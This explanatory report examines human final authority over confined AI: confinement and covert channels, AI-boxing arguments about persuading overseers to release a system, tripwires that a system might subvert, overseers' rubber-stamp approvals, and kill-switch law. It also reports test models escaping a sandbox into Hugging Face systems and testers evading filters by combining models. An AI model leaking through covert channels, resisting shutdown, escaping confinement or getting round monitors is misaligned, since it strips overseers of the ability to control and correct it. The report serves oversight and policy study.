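# Human final authority over confined AI systems, and how enforced limits hold or fail

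## What confinement is and why it was proposed for AI

Confinement, in computing, means restricting what a system can reach, send and receive. It began in computer security as a way to run untrusted programs. Since the early 1990s, writers on artificial intelligence have debated using it on machines more capable than their makers, so that people could benefit from such a machine's work while it could act on the world only through them. Companies already confine the AI systems they build, partially and in several ways, and many plans for more capable systems assume that confinement will hold.

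In this report, an enforced limit is a restriction on what a system may do, imposed by something outside the system's own skills, such as a rule, filter or barrier. A breach occurs when a system acts or reaches beyond an enforced limit. The overseer is the person or body whose job is to watch the system and stop it.

### The confinement problem of 1973

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson imagined a customer who runs a program, which he called a service, that belongs to somebody else. The customer has to give the service private data for it to work; a program that calculates income tax, for example, needs to know the customer's income. Designers already knew how to stop a service from opening files the customer had not handed over, but it could still do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. Bad work produces wrong answers that the customer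 can complain about, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson accepted that some programs might stop working under confinement, but he required that no confined program be able to leak data. He then listed ways a program might leak. The obvious ones include writing the data to a file that the service's owner collects later, or sending the owner a message. Less obviously, the service can encode information in the amount of the bill, which its owner has to receive. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and a second program running at the same time can read the variation as a signal. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. With suitable encoding, such a channel works however faint the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

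A confined program could leak nothing if it kept no memory between runs and called no other program. Lampson rejected this "total isolation" as impractical, because even harmless-looking calls on the supervisor, the core of the operating system, can leak. He proposed a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call other programs if the customer trusts them or if they are confined too. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer must trust it to block the remaining channels one at a time. The customer specifies in advance what the bill will show and how the program will appear to load the machine, and the supervisor enforces this, slowing the program down if necessary. If enforcement takes too many resources, the customer can accept a small leak and limit its size. Lampson thought all of this might be feasible, but he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel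 in a system of even moderate complexity.

On this account, a person imposes confinement on a program while it runs, regardless of the program's own character. The customer has to trust the supervisor instead of the service.

### From untrusted programs to superhuman machines

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could use such machines safely without relying on their docility, by surrounding them with rules or physical barriers and examining what they produced.

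In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave an early and much-quoted rebuttal of Drexler's proposal, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared the confined AI to a person locked in a house with limited access to outside data, whose masters think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. He assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, which a machine might not. He also assumes that the masters act on advice they cannot fully check, which is harder to dispute because advice is worth little if nobody acts on it.

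Vinge had a different objection to building rules into the machine itself. He argued that rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them. Competition would then lead people to choose the more dangerous design, even if the rules worked.

In 1973, Lampson wanted to stop a program from sending information to anyone except its caller, the one party it could safely talk to. In Vinge's house, however, the confined mind could escape through the people it talks to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, presented this problem in a short dialogue in 2002. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that the quality of the hardware makes no difference, because a mind beyond the human level would persuade the programmers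 to let it out: "Humans are not secure." Yudkowsky also role-played the exchange with volunteers but kept the text private.

The proposal became known as "AI boxing". *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry by Bloom and Multicore on the research site Alignment Forum, defines it as the attempt to isolate a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison. Bloom and Multicore report the usual claim that a boxed system will be harmless even if its goals are hostile to people, but they do not expect a box to hold a superintelligence in the long term. The measures they list include periodically resetting the system's memory, which is close to Lampson's requirement that a confined program remember nothing between runs.

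In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the ideal version of confinement as a "leakproof" singularity. Developers would create the first advanced systems inside a simulated world, watch how they behaved, and only then decide whether to give them access to ours. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement was impossible, or at least pointless, because a system is no use to people who never observe it, and observing it lets out information that may influence them. He also added a condition that Lampson had not needed, which was that information must not leak in. A sufficiently intelligent system with access to human writing could work out what would persuade its observers to release it. Chalmers still thought that, for early systems far from the superhuman extreme, a simulated world was almost certainly safer than a physical body, and he suggested removing the barriers in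 stages as confidence grew.

### Bostrom's division

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted these proposals into a scheme in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and much later writing uses his terms. A commentary on the relevant chapter, published the same year by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, traces the scheme to what economists call the principal-agent problem. This problem arises when one person hires another to act for them and cannot be sure that the other does so. For example, a house-buyer who sends someone to view properties does not know how many that person saw. An AI project has two such problems. The familiar one is that sponsors cannot be sure their engineers are acting for them. The new one, which Bostrom called the control problem, is that the engineers cannot be sure the machine is acting for them.

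Bostrom saw two general ways to control an AI: capability control and motivation selection. *Capability control method*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the first as restricting what an AI can do. Motivation selection tries to restrict what it wants to do. Bostrom divided capability control into four kinds.

Boxing, or confinement, can be physical or informational. A metal enclosure that blocks radio signals is a physical box. An informational box might be a text terminal that lets the system answer only yes or no. Narrowing the channel makes the system harder to misuse but also less useful.

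Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. In Bostrom's most detailed example, the designers build an AI whose final goal is to receive secret numbers, or reward tokens, which people hand over one by one and can destroy if it tries to seize them. The first token gives the system 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the next gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than 1%. If the total satisfaction still to come is 1, rebelling loses the system at least 0.0099 in expectation compared with cooperating. All the tokens after the next one are together worth only 0.01, and a cooperating system would get nearly all of that anyway, so it could gain almost nothing by rebelling. The calculation fails if the system doubts that people will keep handing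 over tokens. IEET's commentator also found the category confusing because it seems to overlap with motivation selection, and the example supports him, since it works only if the designers have first given the AI a very specific goal.

Bostrom used "stunting" to mean weakening the system itself by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow supply of facts, such as data on peptide chemistry alone. The system may find a way around the handicap if the stunting is too light, but too much reduces it to ordinary software. Even narrow data may reveal more than its suppliers intend, because chemistry data contains hints about the instruments and people that produced it.

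Tripwires are tests that shut the system down when they detect something dangerous. For instance, developers might install a fake internet connection that triggers the off switch if the system tries to use it. Other tripwires watch for a sudden gain in ability or for suspicious changes in the system's internal processing. Bostrom considered tripwires useful mainly during development. A very capable system might subvert them, and the IEET commentary notes that developers may lose patience with tripwires that keep shutting down their project.

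### Confinement of present systems

Very large numbers of people send requests to today's commercial AI systems, which do not run in sealed hardware with a single gatekeeper. Many of these systems work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent with no access to anything outside itself would be as useless as Lampson's totally isolated program, so developers grant some access and block the rest.

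A developer who uses an agent to repair software will typically start it in a sandbox, a computing environment built to confine the programs that run in it. One common form is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and has its own files and memory. The agent can change or delete whatever it finds there, and the developer can discard the whole environment afterwards. The software that maintains the simulation has the role of Lampson's supervisor, so any flaw in that software weakens the confinement.

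Network restrictions limit what the sandbox can contact. The developer may block all network access or permit a short list of addresses, such as a public code library that the repair requires. Each permitted address is what Lampson called a legitimate channel, which exists for a good reason but which a program could still use for something else.

Filters check a request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user, and can block either if they classify it as dangerous. They are easy to confuse with a model's own refusal to answer, but a refusal comes from training and belongs on the motivation side of Bostrom's division. A filter is separate from the model and works regardless of the model's inclinations, although it can only block what it recognises.

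Restricted release limits who can use an AI system rather than confining the system itself. A developer may give a few chosen organisations early access, or reserve some of the system's abilities for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

All of these measures depend on the security of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, but the sandbox, filters and rules of release apply only to the developer's own copies. A developer that wants to keep control therefore stores the weights on secure machines, gives few employees access to them, and sends users only the model's answers. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control.

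This kind of box is looser than the ones in the older proposals, because its owners deliberately gave it many openings. Chalmers's condition on what information gets in is also already broken, because today's language models learn from enormous collections of human writing before anyone puts them in a sandbox.

### The premise and its appeal

Plans that rely on confinement for much stronger systems assume three things. The system is highly capable, perhaps able to do work that its overseers could not. People confine it with some combination of the measures above. And people keep final authority over it, meaning that no other party in the arrangement can overrule them, so when they reject its advice or switch it off, the decision takes effect.

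Confining an AI is attractive for the same reason confinement attracted Lampson's customer, which is that it seems to let people use a system without having to trust it. To trust a machine because of its goals, people would have to know what those goals are, and Bostrom argued that they can't learn this by watching it behave well. Engineers can inspect and repair a barrier without knowing the machine's goals. People who disagree about the machine can also agree on the barrier, since optimists lose little by using it and pessimists would not proceed without it.

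Some readers have thought that the third part hardly needs defending. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought the book gave too little attention to cutting the power by hand, at the power station if necessary. It also quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who sees the matter as an engineering problem and says that people will reprogram an AI if they dislike what it decides. Both men assume that people would notice the trouble in time and still be able to act.

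The guide itself is less optimistic about the benefits of confinement. In its assessment, boxing, stunting and tripwires seem more like ways to stall a superintelligence than ways to use one fully, and a careful project might lose its lead to a careless one in the meantime. This may be too pessimistic, the guide adds, because a controlled system could turn out to be nearly as useful as a trusted one, or could help people reach a safer position. How heavily a plan relies on the premise therefore depends on how long the confinement must last. The first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue wanted the box only until the programmers were convinced, and Chalmers meant to remove the barriers in stages. A plan in which people never come to trust the system needs the confinement to hold for as long as the system runs.

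## Final authority on paper and in practice

Human final authority over a machine can be formal or practical. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision. Practical authority is the power to make it, or to overrule it in time and have the ruling take effect. A constitutional monarch who signs whatever parliament sends has plenty of formal authority but almost no practical authority. Plans that rely on confinement require practical authority, because the right to switch a machine off protects nobody if no one manages to use it. Laws, contracts and company policies mostly grant formal authority, which is easier to write down and much easier to check.

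### Aghion and Tirole's model

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled the distinction mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), where they call practical authority "real authority." In their model, a principal, such as the owner of a firm, has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate can recommend one. At first neither knows what each project is worth, and at least one would be disastrous, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Both then investigate. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate independently learns this with probability e.

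If the principal is informed, she picks the option she prefers, whatever the subordinate thinks. If only the subordinate is informed, the principal accepts the subordinate's recommendation because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

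Suppose E and e are both 0.6. The principal decides in 60% of cases and the subordinate in 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. In the remaining 16%, nothing happens. Now suppose the work becomes too hard or too plentiful for the principal to follow, while the subordinate gets better at it, so that E falls to 0.05 and e rises to 0.95. The subordinate then decides in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases, and the principal in 5%. Her formal authority has not changed, since she may still reject any recommendation, but she rarely knows enough to have a reason to.

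The principal may even prefer this. Aghion and Tirole use α for the probability that the subordinate's favourite project is also the best one for her. Suppose her best project is worth 1 to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth nothing to her if it is a different project. Ignoring the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is E + (1 − E)eα. That is 0.6 + 0.24α in the first case and about 0.05 + 0.90α in the second, so she does better in the second whenever α is above roughly 0.83. She also saves the effort of investigating. An overseer with a capable and mostly well-behaved machine is in much the same position, and could give up practical authority without anyone taking it from her.

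The result assumes that the subordinate never recommends the disastrous project, because it would be a disaster for the subordinate as well as the principal. That is reasonable for an employee but doubtful for a machine that people have confined because they do not trust it. If 99 out of 100 of a machine's recommendations are each worth 1 to the principal and the other loses her 100, following them blindly is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, on average. She would do slightly better to refuse every recommendation she could not check, although that would be hard to believe after 99 good ones in a row.

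### Five conditions for practical authority

In the model one number, E, covers everything that allows the principal to decide for herself. A person who oversees a running machine needs several separate things. She has to find out what it is doing and be able to tell whether that is acceptable, and she has to do both before the harm is done. The model also takes for granted that her ruling takes effect and that overruling the subordinate does her no damage. Neither is guaranteed with a machine that is already at work. Practical authority over it therefore has five conditions:

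1. The overseer knows what is happening.
2. The overseer can judge it.
3. The overseer can act in time.
4. The overseer has a stop that works.
5. The overseer can bear the cost of using it.

If any of these five conditions fails, the machine's decision stands. As a hypothetical example, if each condition holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold, all five hold in about 59% of cases (0.9^5).

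Other writers have arrived at parts of this list. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether people can assess what AI systems can do, recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention can still work. Their question leaves out what would be lost by stopping. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that designers have to build human authority into the system, because having a person somewhere in the chain does not preserve it. In their design, authorised staff can reject an output without stopping the work, and can see which model, data and rules produced it. Unclear or serious cases go automatically to someone more senior, and no output can trigger a consequential action by itself.

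If a machine can act until somebody objects, it will go ahead when its overseer isn't paying attention. Requiring it to wait for approval means that inattention only delays the work. The requirement fails, however, if the overseer approves requests without reviewing them.

An official who must approve every action an AI system proposes, and who receives 400 proposals in an eight-hour day, has 72 seconds for each. The official knows what the system proposes and can block it by refusing, and a single refusal would do little harm. But 72 seconds may be too short to judge a complicated proposal, so the official signs anyway. On paper, a human has authorised all 400 actions. No one could detect the problem from the signatures alone, because an official who read everything carefully and found nothing wrong would leave the same ones. An employer could tell the difference by planting a few proposals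 that anyone who read them would refuse.

Suppose a group of hospitals has handed its prescriptions, staffing and bed allocation to one AI system and no longer employs the people who used to do this work. The managers can see that the system is making harmful choices and understand why they are harmful, and they have a switch that would stop it within a second. They don't use the switch because a shutdown would hurt more patients than the errors do, so every condition holds except the last. Such dependence usually grows gradually, but the harm a shutdown would cause depends partly on preparation. A backup that staff have practised using reduces that harm.

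### Human review when machines produce more

Software development is a good place to look for reviewers who approve everything, because programmers leave records. A programmer who wants to change shared code normally submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect and comment on before someone merges it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

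The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that human reviewers approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. Automated reviewers' coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. Late in the period, the company also began to approve changes automatically.

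None of these figures measures E directly, since a reviewer can read a change closely and approve it without comment, or leave a comment that shows little understanding. They do suggest that human review grew more slowly than the work that needed it, and that most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written changes than with human-written ones. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review.

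Code quality did not visibly suffer. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss incidents and problems that build up slowly. Perhaps the missing reviews had never caught much, but that would not restore anyone's practical authority, because a person who had not looked at a change was in no position to stop it.

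This was one unusually enthusiastic company, and results from wider samples are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this rate hardly changed after AI agents arrived. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few very active people. The rate fell below 30% among contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of these contributors' pull requests in early 2024, before they had such agents, so the agents cannot account for all of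 the shortfall.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, where volunteers often do the reviewing, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person together with an AI received no outside review or comment. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, though one would expect a careful project to check their work more closely.

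All of this evidence comes from software, where people can often undo a mistake after they find it. Light review is therefore more sensible there than for a medical treatment or a weapon. For the same reason, the studies cannot show how closely people would check a machine if they believed that a single approval might be irreversible.

### Which people have the last word

The claim that "people" keep final authority does not specify which people. An engineer on duty, the company's directors, a customer and a government minister may all believe they can stop the same system, and they may disagree about when to stop it. At most one of them has authority that no one else can overrule.

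Wei and Shu examine this problem between a supplier and a customer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. In early 2026 the two publicly disagreed over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, especially for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon treated the company as a supply-chain risk. Wei and Shu conclude that a supplier can shape an army's decisions from outside the chain of command by training a model to refuse certain tasks, altering the model in an update, or withdrawing the service. The army may not be able to learn why the model refused, and over time its staff may begin to limit their plans to what the supplier allows.

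Their remedy is for the state to own the software layer that sends tasks to models, checks the results and authorises action, so that the state can replace one supplier's model with another's. The argument is conceptual, and they report no test of the design. If it worked, it would move practical authority from the supplier to the state. People who think elected governments should decide how the models are used would welcome that, but it would also remove the supplier's refusals as a safeguard against the government. The design would do little to help an officer who cannot judge what the model recommends.

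### Powers that governments already have

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a widely used model out of service. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

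Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on the same day. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the restrictions four days later, although limits on Mythos 5 remained for organisations outside the United States.

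The episode is fairly good evidence that officials can stop a commercial model quickly, at least when its developer obeys and controls the machines it runs on. The company stopped much more than the order required because it had no way to carry out a narrower stop. The interruption lasted 18 days, so it provides little evidence about whether a government could cope with the effects of a long shutdown.

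Writing for Lawfare, a site on national-security law, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein objected to how the government had done it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset, but no coherent legal framework for when to use that power or by what standard. Legislators designed export controls to keep technology away from foreigners, so they offer little guidance on when a model is too dangerous for anyone to use. Britain's export law could probably be used on AI in a similar way, according to Mondaq, but its main purpose is also to stop transfers abroad. Lawyers interviewed by Slaughter and May say it is also unclear who in Washington decides. The treasury secretary was reportedly the point of contact when Amazon raised its concerns, although he does not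 directly oversee the testing of AI.

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security ten days before the Commerce Department acted. It told agencies to set a classified threshold for "covered frontier models" and to draw up a framework for the government to examine such models for 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but officials shortened the period after industry complained. Developers can decline to take part. The government therefore has no general power to insist on seeing a model before release, but it can cut off access afterwards on grounds it does not have to set out in advance.

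Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 places on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a risk on a European scale, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

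A provider in Europe can therefore read beforehand what might lead to an order, and it will often have a chance to negotiate, because the Commission may open a formal dialogue before it asks for anything. This is fairer than what happened to Anthropic and probably slower. The Commission's authority mainly covers what providers sell in Europe. Withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop its developer from running it in California, and the Commission cannot use this power on a model the developer has not released.

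### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the US Congress, H.R. 9917, would give one official explicit power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the 13 July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

The bill would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It would cover only companies that operate such a system, offer it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses would be exempt. The secretary of homeland security would have to issue a rule each year updating the definitions of covered companies and systems.

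These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. If companies prepared such backups, the secretary could order a stop with less disruption, even for systems that would otherwise be too important to shut down.

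A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The term includes sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The secretary, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, could determine that an incident had occurred and then order any action proportionate to it.

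The company would then have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would verify this. The company could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

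Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that Homeland Security would have no direct access to the developer's servers, and the developer's own staff would carry out a shutdown order. The secretary would have formal authority, but its practical effect would depend on the company's compliance. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher figure comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines for refusing, so the secretary might have to rely on the attorney general to sue.

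The bill would give companies up to 15 days to report, which is slow for an emergency law. In the breach that drew attention to the bill, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece that Lieu's office has posted, reports that they were loose for four days. A company that took the full 15 days would have told the secretary long after such an episode was over. Officials could act sooner if they learned of it some other way, and the bill would give them power to investigate.

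The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ended in early January. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, which should help him in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

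Broadband Breakfast gives two reasons to think the breach would not have triggered the bill's emergency power. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in an internal test of the models' hacking abilities. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to third parties, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* says the breach would "probably not" have triggered the power, based on the testing exclusion alone.

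The exclusion of testing is the harder problem for the bill's supporters. The bill defines red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, as taking place in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that models which have entered another company's computers have left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and an evaluation that OpenAI designed and ran easily fits that description.

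The limit on third parties is less certain than the news reports suggest, because it is part of the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system. If a company has to qualify separately for each model, an unreleased model can never count, since outsiders cannot use it and it earns nothing. If qualifying through one model makes a company responsible for all of its large models, OpenAI's unreleased model might count. Roll Call also reports that the agent combined the unreleased model with one from OpenAI's GPT line. The secretary could settle whether unreleased models count in the yearly update of the definitions. The draft gives the secretary no such power over the definition of an incident, so only Congress could clearly extend that definition to testing.

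The mismatch arose because the drafters did not write the bill with the breach in mind, although Lieu and Moran cited the breach when they announced the bill. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI said that its models were involved.

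Excluding tests makes sense because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding what they can do, and without an exclusion every successful experiment of this kind would be a federal incident. Congress could keep that protection and still cover a breach by excluding only behaviour that stays within the test. A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), which deals mainly with transparency, audits and reporting, comes closer to this. Its list of critical safety incidents makes an exception for deceptive behaviour during evaluations, but none for "loss of control".

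### The argument over who may order a shutdown

Roll Call reports that Lieu argues for the bill on the grounds that powerful systems can behave dangerously or resist human intervention, so companies need a way to stop them and the government needs clear authority and a process for ordering companies to do so. Moran wants people to keep the ability to control what they build as AI advances. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says that no current law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down.

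Steinhauser's point supports the duty to have a working stop. The government's right to order its use is a separate matter, and critics mostly attack that right. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law to immediately stop a cyber intrusion. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official requirement and stop competing to do better. The article accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. Its complaint that the bill is a hasty reaction to one incident is inconsistent with the draft's date.

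Thierer's doubt about speed seems right for an intrusion that lasts a few days. It is weaker for a model that stays dangerous for months, and in June a government order took a commercial model out of service within a day. His worry about a minimum standard applies to most safety rules, and how serious it is depends on how much companies would do without such a standard.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, another Lawfare article, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that proposals for kill switches leave dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 is clearer than the export order about who would act, since it names one official and the people to consult. It is vaguer about when action would be justified. An AI system that merely misunderstood its task could be said to pursue a goal that nobody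 intended, and this part of the definition requires no minimum amount of harm. The requirement that the secretary's action be proportionate offers some protection, but the secretary would be the first to judge whether it was, and a company would have to obey before any court had reviewed the order.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes what the official would need to find out to issue an effective order: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to verify that it has worked. A single malicious customer is fairly easy to deal with, because the developer can block the account. An agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several switches, which may belong to cloud companies, network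 operators or the owners of individual data centres. Under H.R. 9917, the emergency order goes to the company that the law covers, which may be unable to stop the system if it is by then running on somebody else's machines.

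## Not allowed to act and not able to act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let an official order a company to disable one of a system's abilities. The company would probably do this by adding a filter, because nobody has a reliable way to remove a single skill from a trained model. The system would still have the ability and could use it again if the filter failed. A user might be unable to tell such a system from one that had never learned the skill.

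### Four reasons why a system does not act

Suppose someone asks four AI systems to break into a company's network, and none of them does it. The first does not know how. The second knows how, but its developers trained it to refuse. The third would do it, but a filter blocks the request before it reaches the system. The fourth could do it, and only an instruction to leave the network alone stops it. These reasons appear in the table as incapacity, trained refusal, barrier and instruction.

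| Reason | What the limit depends on | What would end it | How an observer could identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | What the system has learned, and the tools, information and running time it has | More training, better tools, more time, or someone who supplies the missing knowledge | The system still fails when nothing forbids the task and skilled testers have tried hard to make it succeed |
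| Trained refusal | Habits that training produced, and the system's recognition that the request is a forbidden one | Further training, or a request that the system does not recognise | A version without the refusal training does the task |
| Barrier | Software or equipment outside the model, and the people who maintain it | An operator who switches it off, a flaw in it, or a copy of the weights running elsewhere | The same model does the task once the operator removes the barrier |
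| Instruction | The system reading the instruction, applying it correctly and following it | A new or conflicting instruction, or the system concluding that the old one does not apply | The system behaves differently when the operator changes the wording |

Unlike barriers, trained refusals and instructions work only when the model complies, and instructions also depend on the model interpreting the wording as the author meant it. A model's inability to do something requires no cooperation or upkeep, which makes it attractive as a form of safety, but that inability can end without anyone deciding to end it.

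An AI system may fail to carry out a harmful request because a filter blocks it, because it refuses, or because it lacks the skill. Several of these reasons usually apply at once, so removing one may only expose the next. If a tester switches off the filter and the system still doesn't comply, it may be refusing. If it complies once the refusals are removed, it already had the skill. To show that the system can't do the task, a tester has to remove every restriction and see it still fail. With a commercial model, usually only the developer or someone the developer gives access to can do that.

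### One model under two names

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

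Fable 5.1's cybersecurity barrier has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity across all traffic and flags exchanges that seem to concern hacking. A separate model then examines those exchanges, and its assessment is combined with the probe's to determine whether to block them. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic had used a similar arrangement in June for an earlier pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives.

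This can make tests misleading. Fable 5.1 scores almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so Anthropic did not publish separate results for it. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a working attack in 245 of 250 trials on an old version of Firefox. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221, and Claude Opus 5, another recent model, in 131. The trials supplied known crashes as starting points and left out some of the browser's defences, so an attack on a real browser would be harder. Still, a tester who had only Fable 5.1, and did not know about the fallback to a different model, could reasonably have reported that Fable 5.1 lacked the skill.

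Anthropic also measured how much instructions reduce harmful responses. With the production filters off, it gave the model harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. The model responded harmfully 5.33% of the time when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives before a conversation begins). With the system prompt Anthropic uses on its own website, the rate fell to 0.47%, about one-eleventh as high, with no change to the weights. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. A company that builds its own product on the model without writing safety instructions still starts from the 5.33% rate.

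Outside testers at Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to test the barrier, and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they did get one by also using a second, less capable model. A developer can filter what its own model produces, but it cannot control what a user then does with someone else's model. Anthropic describes getting past its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but possible.

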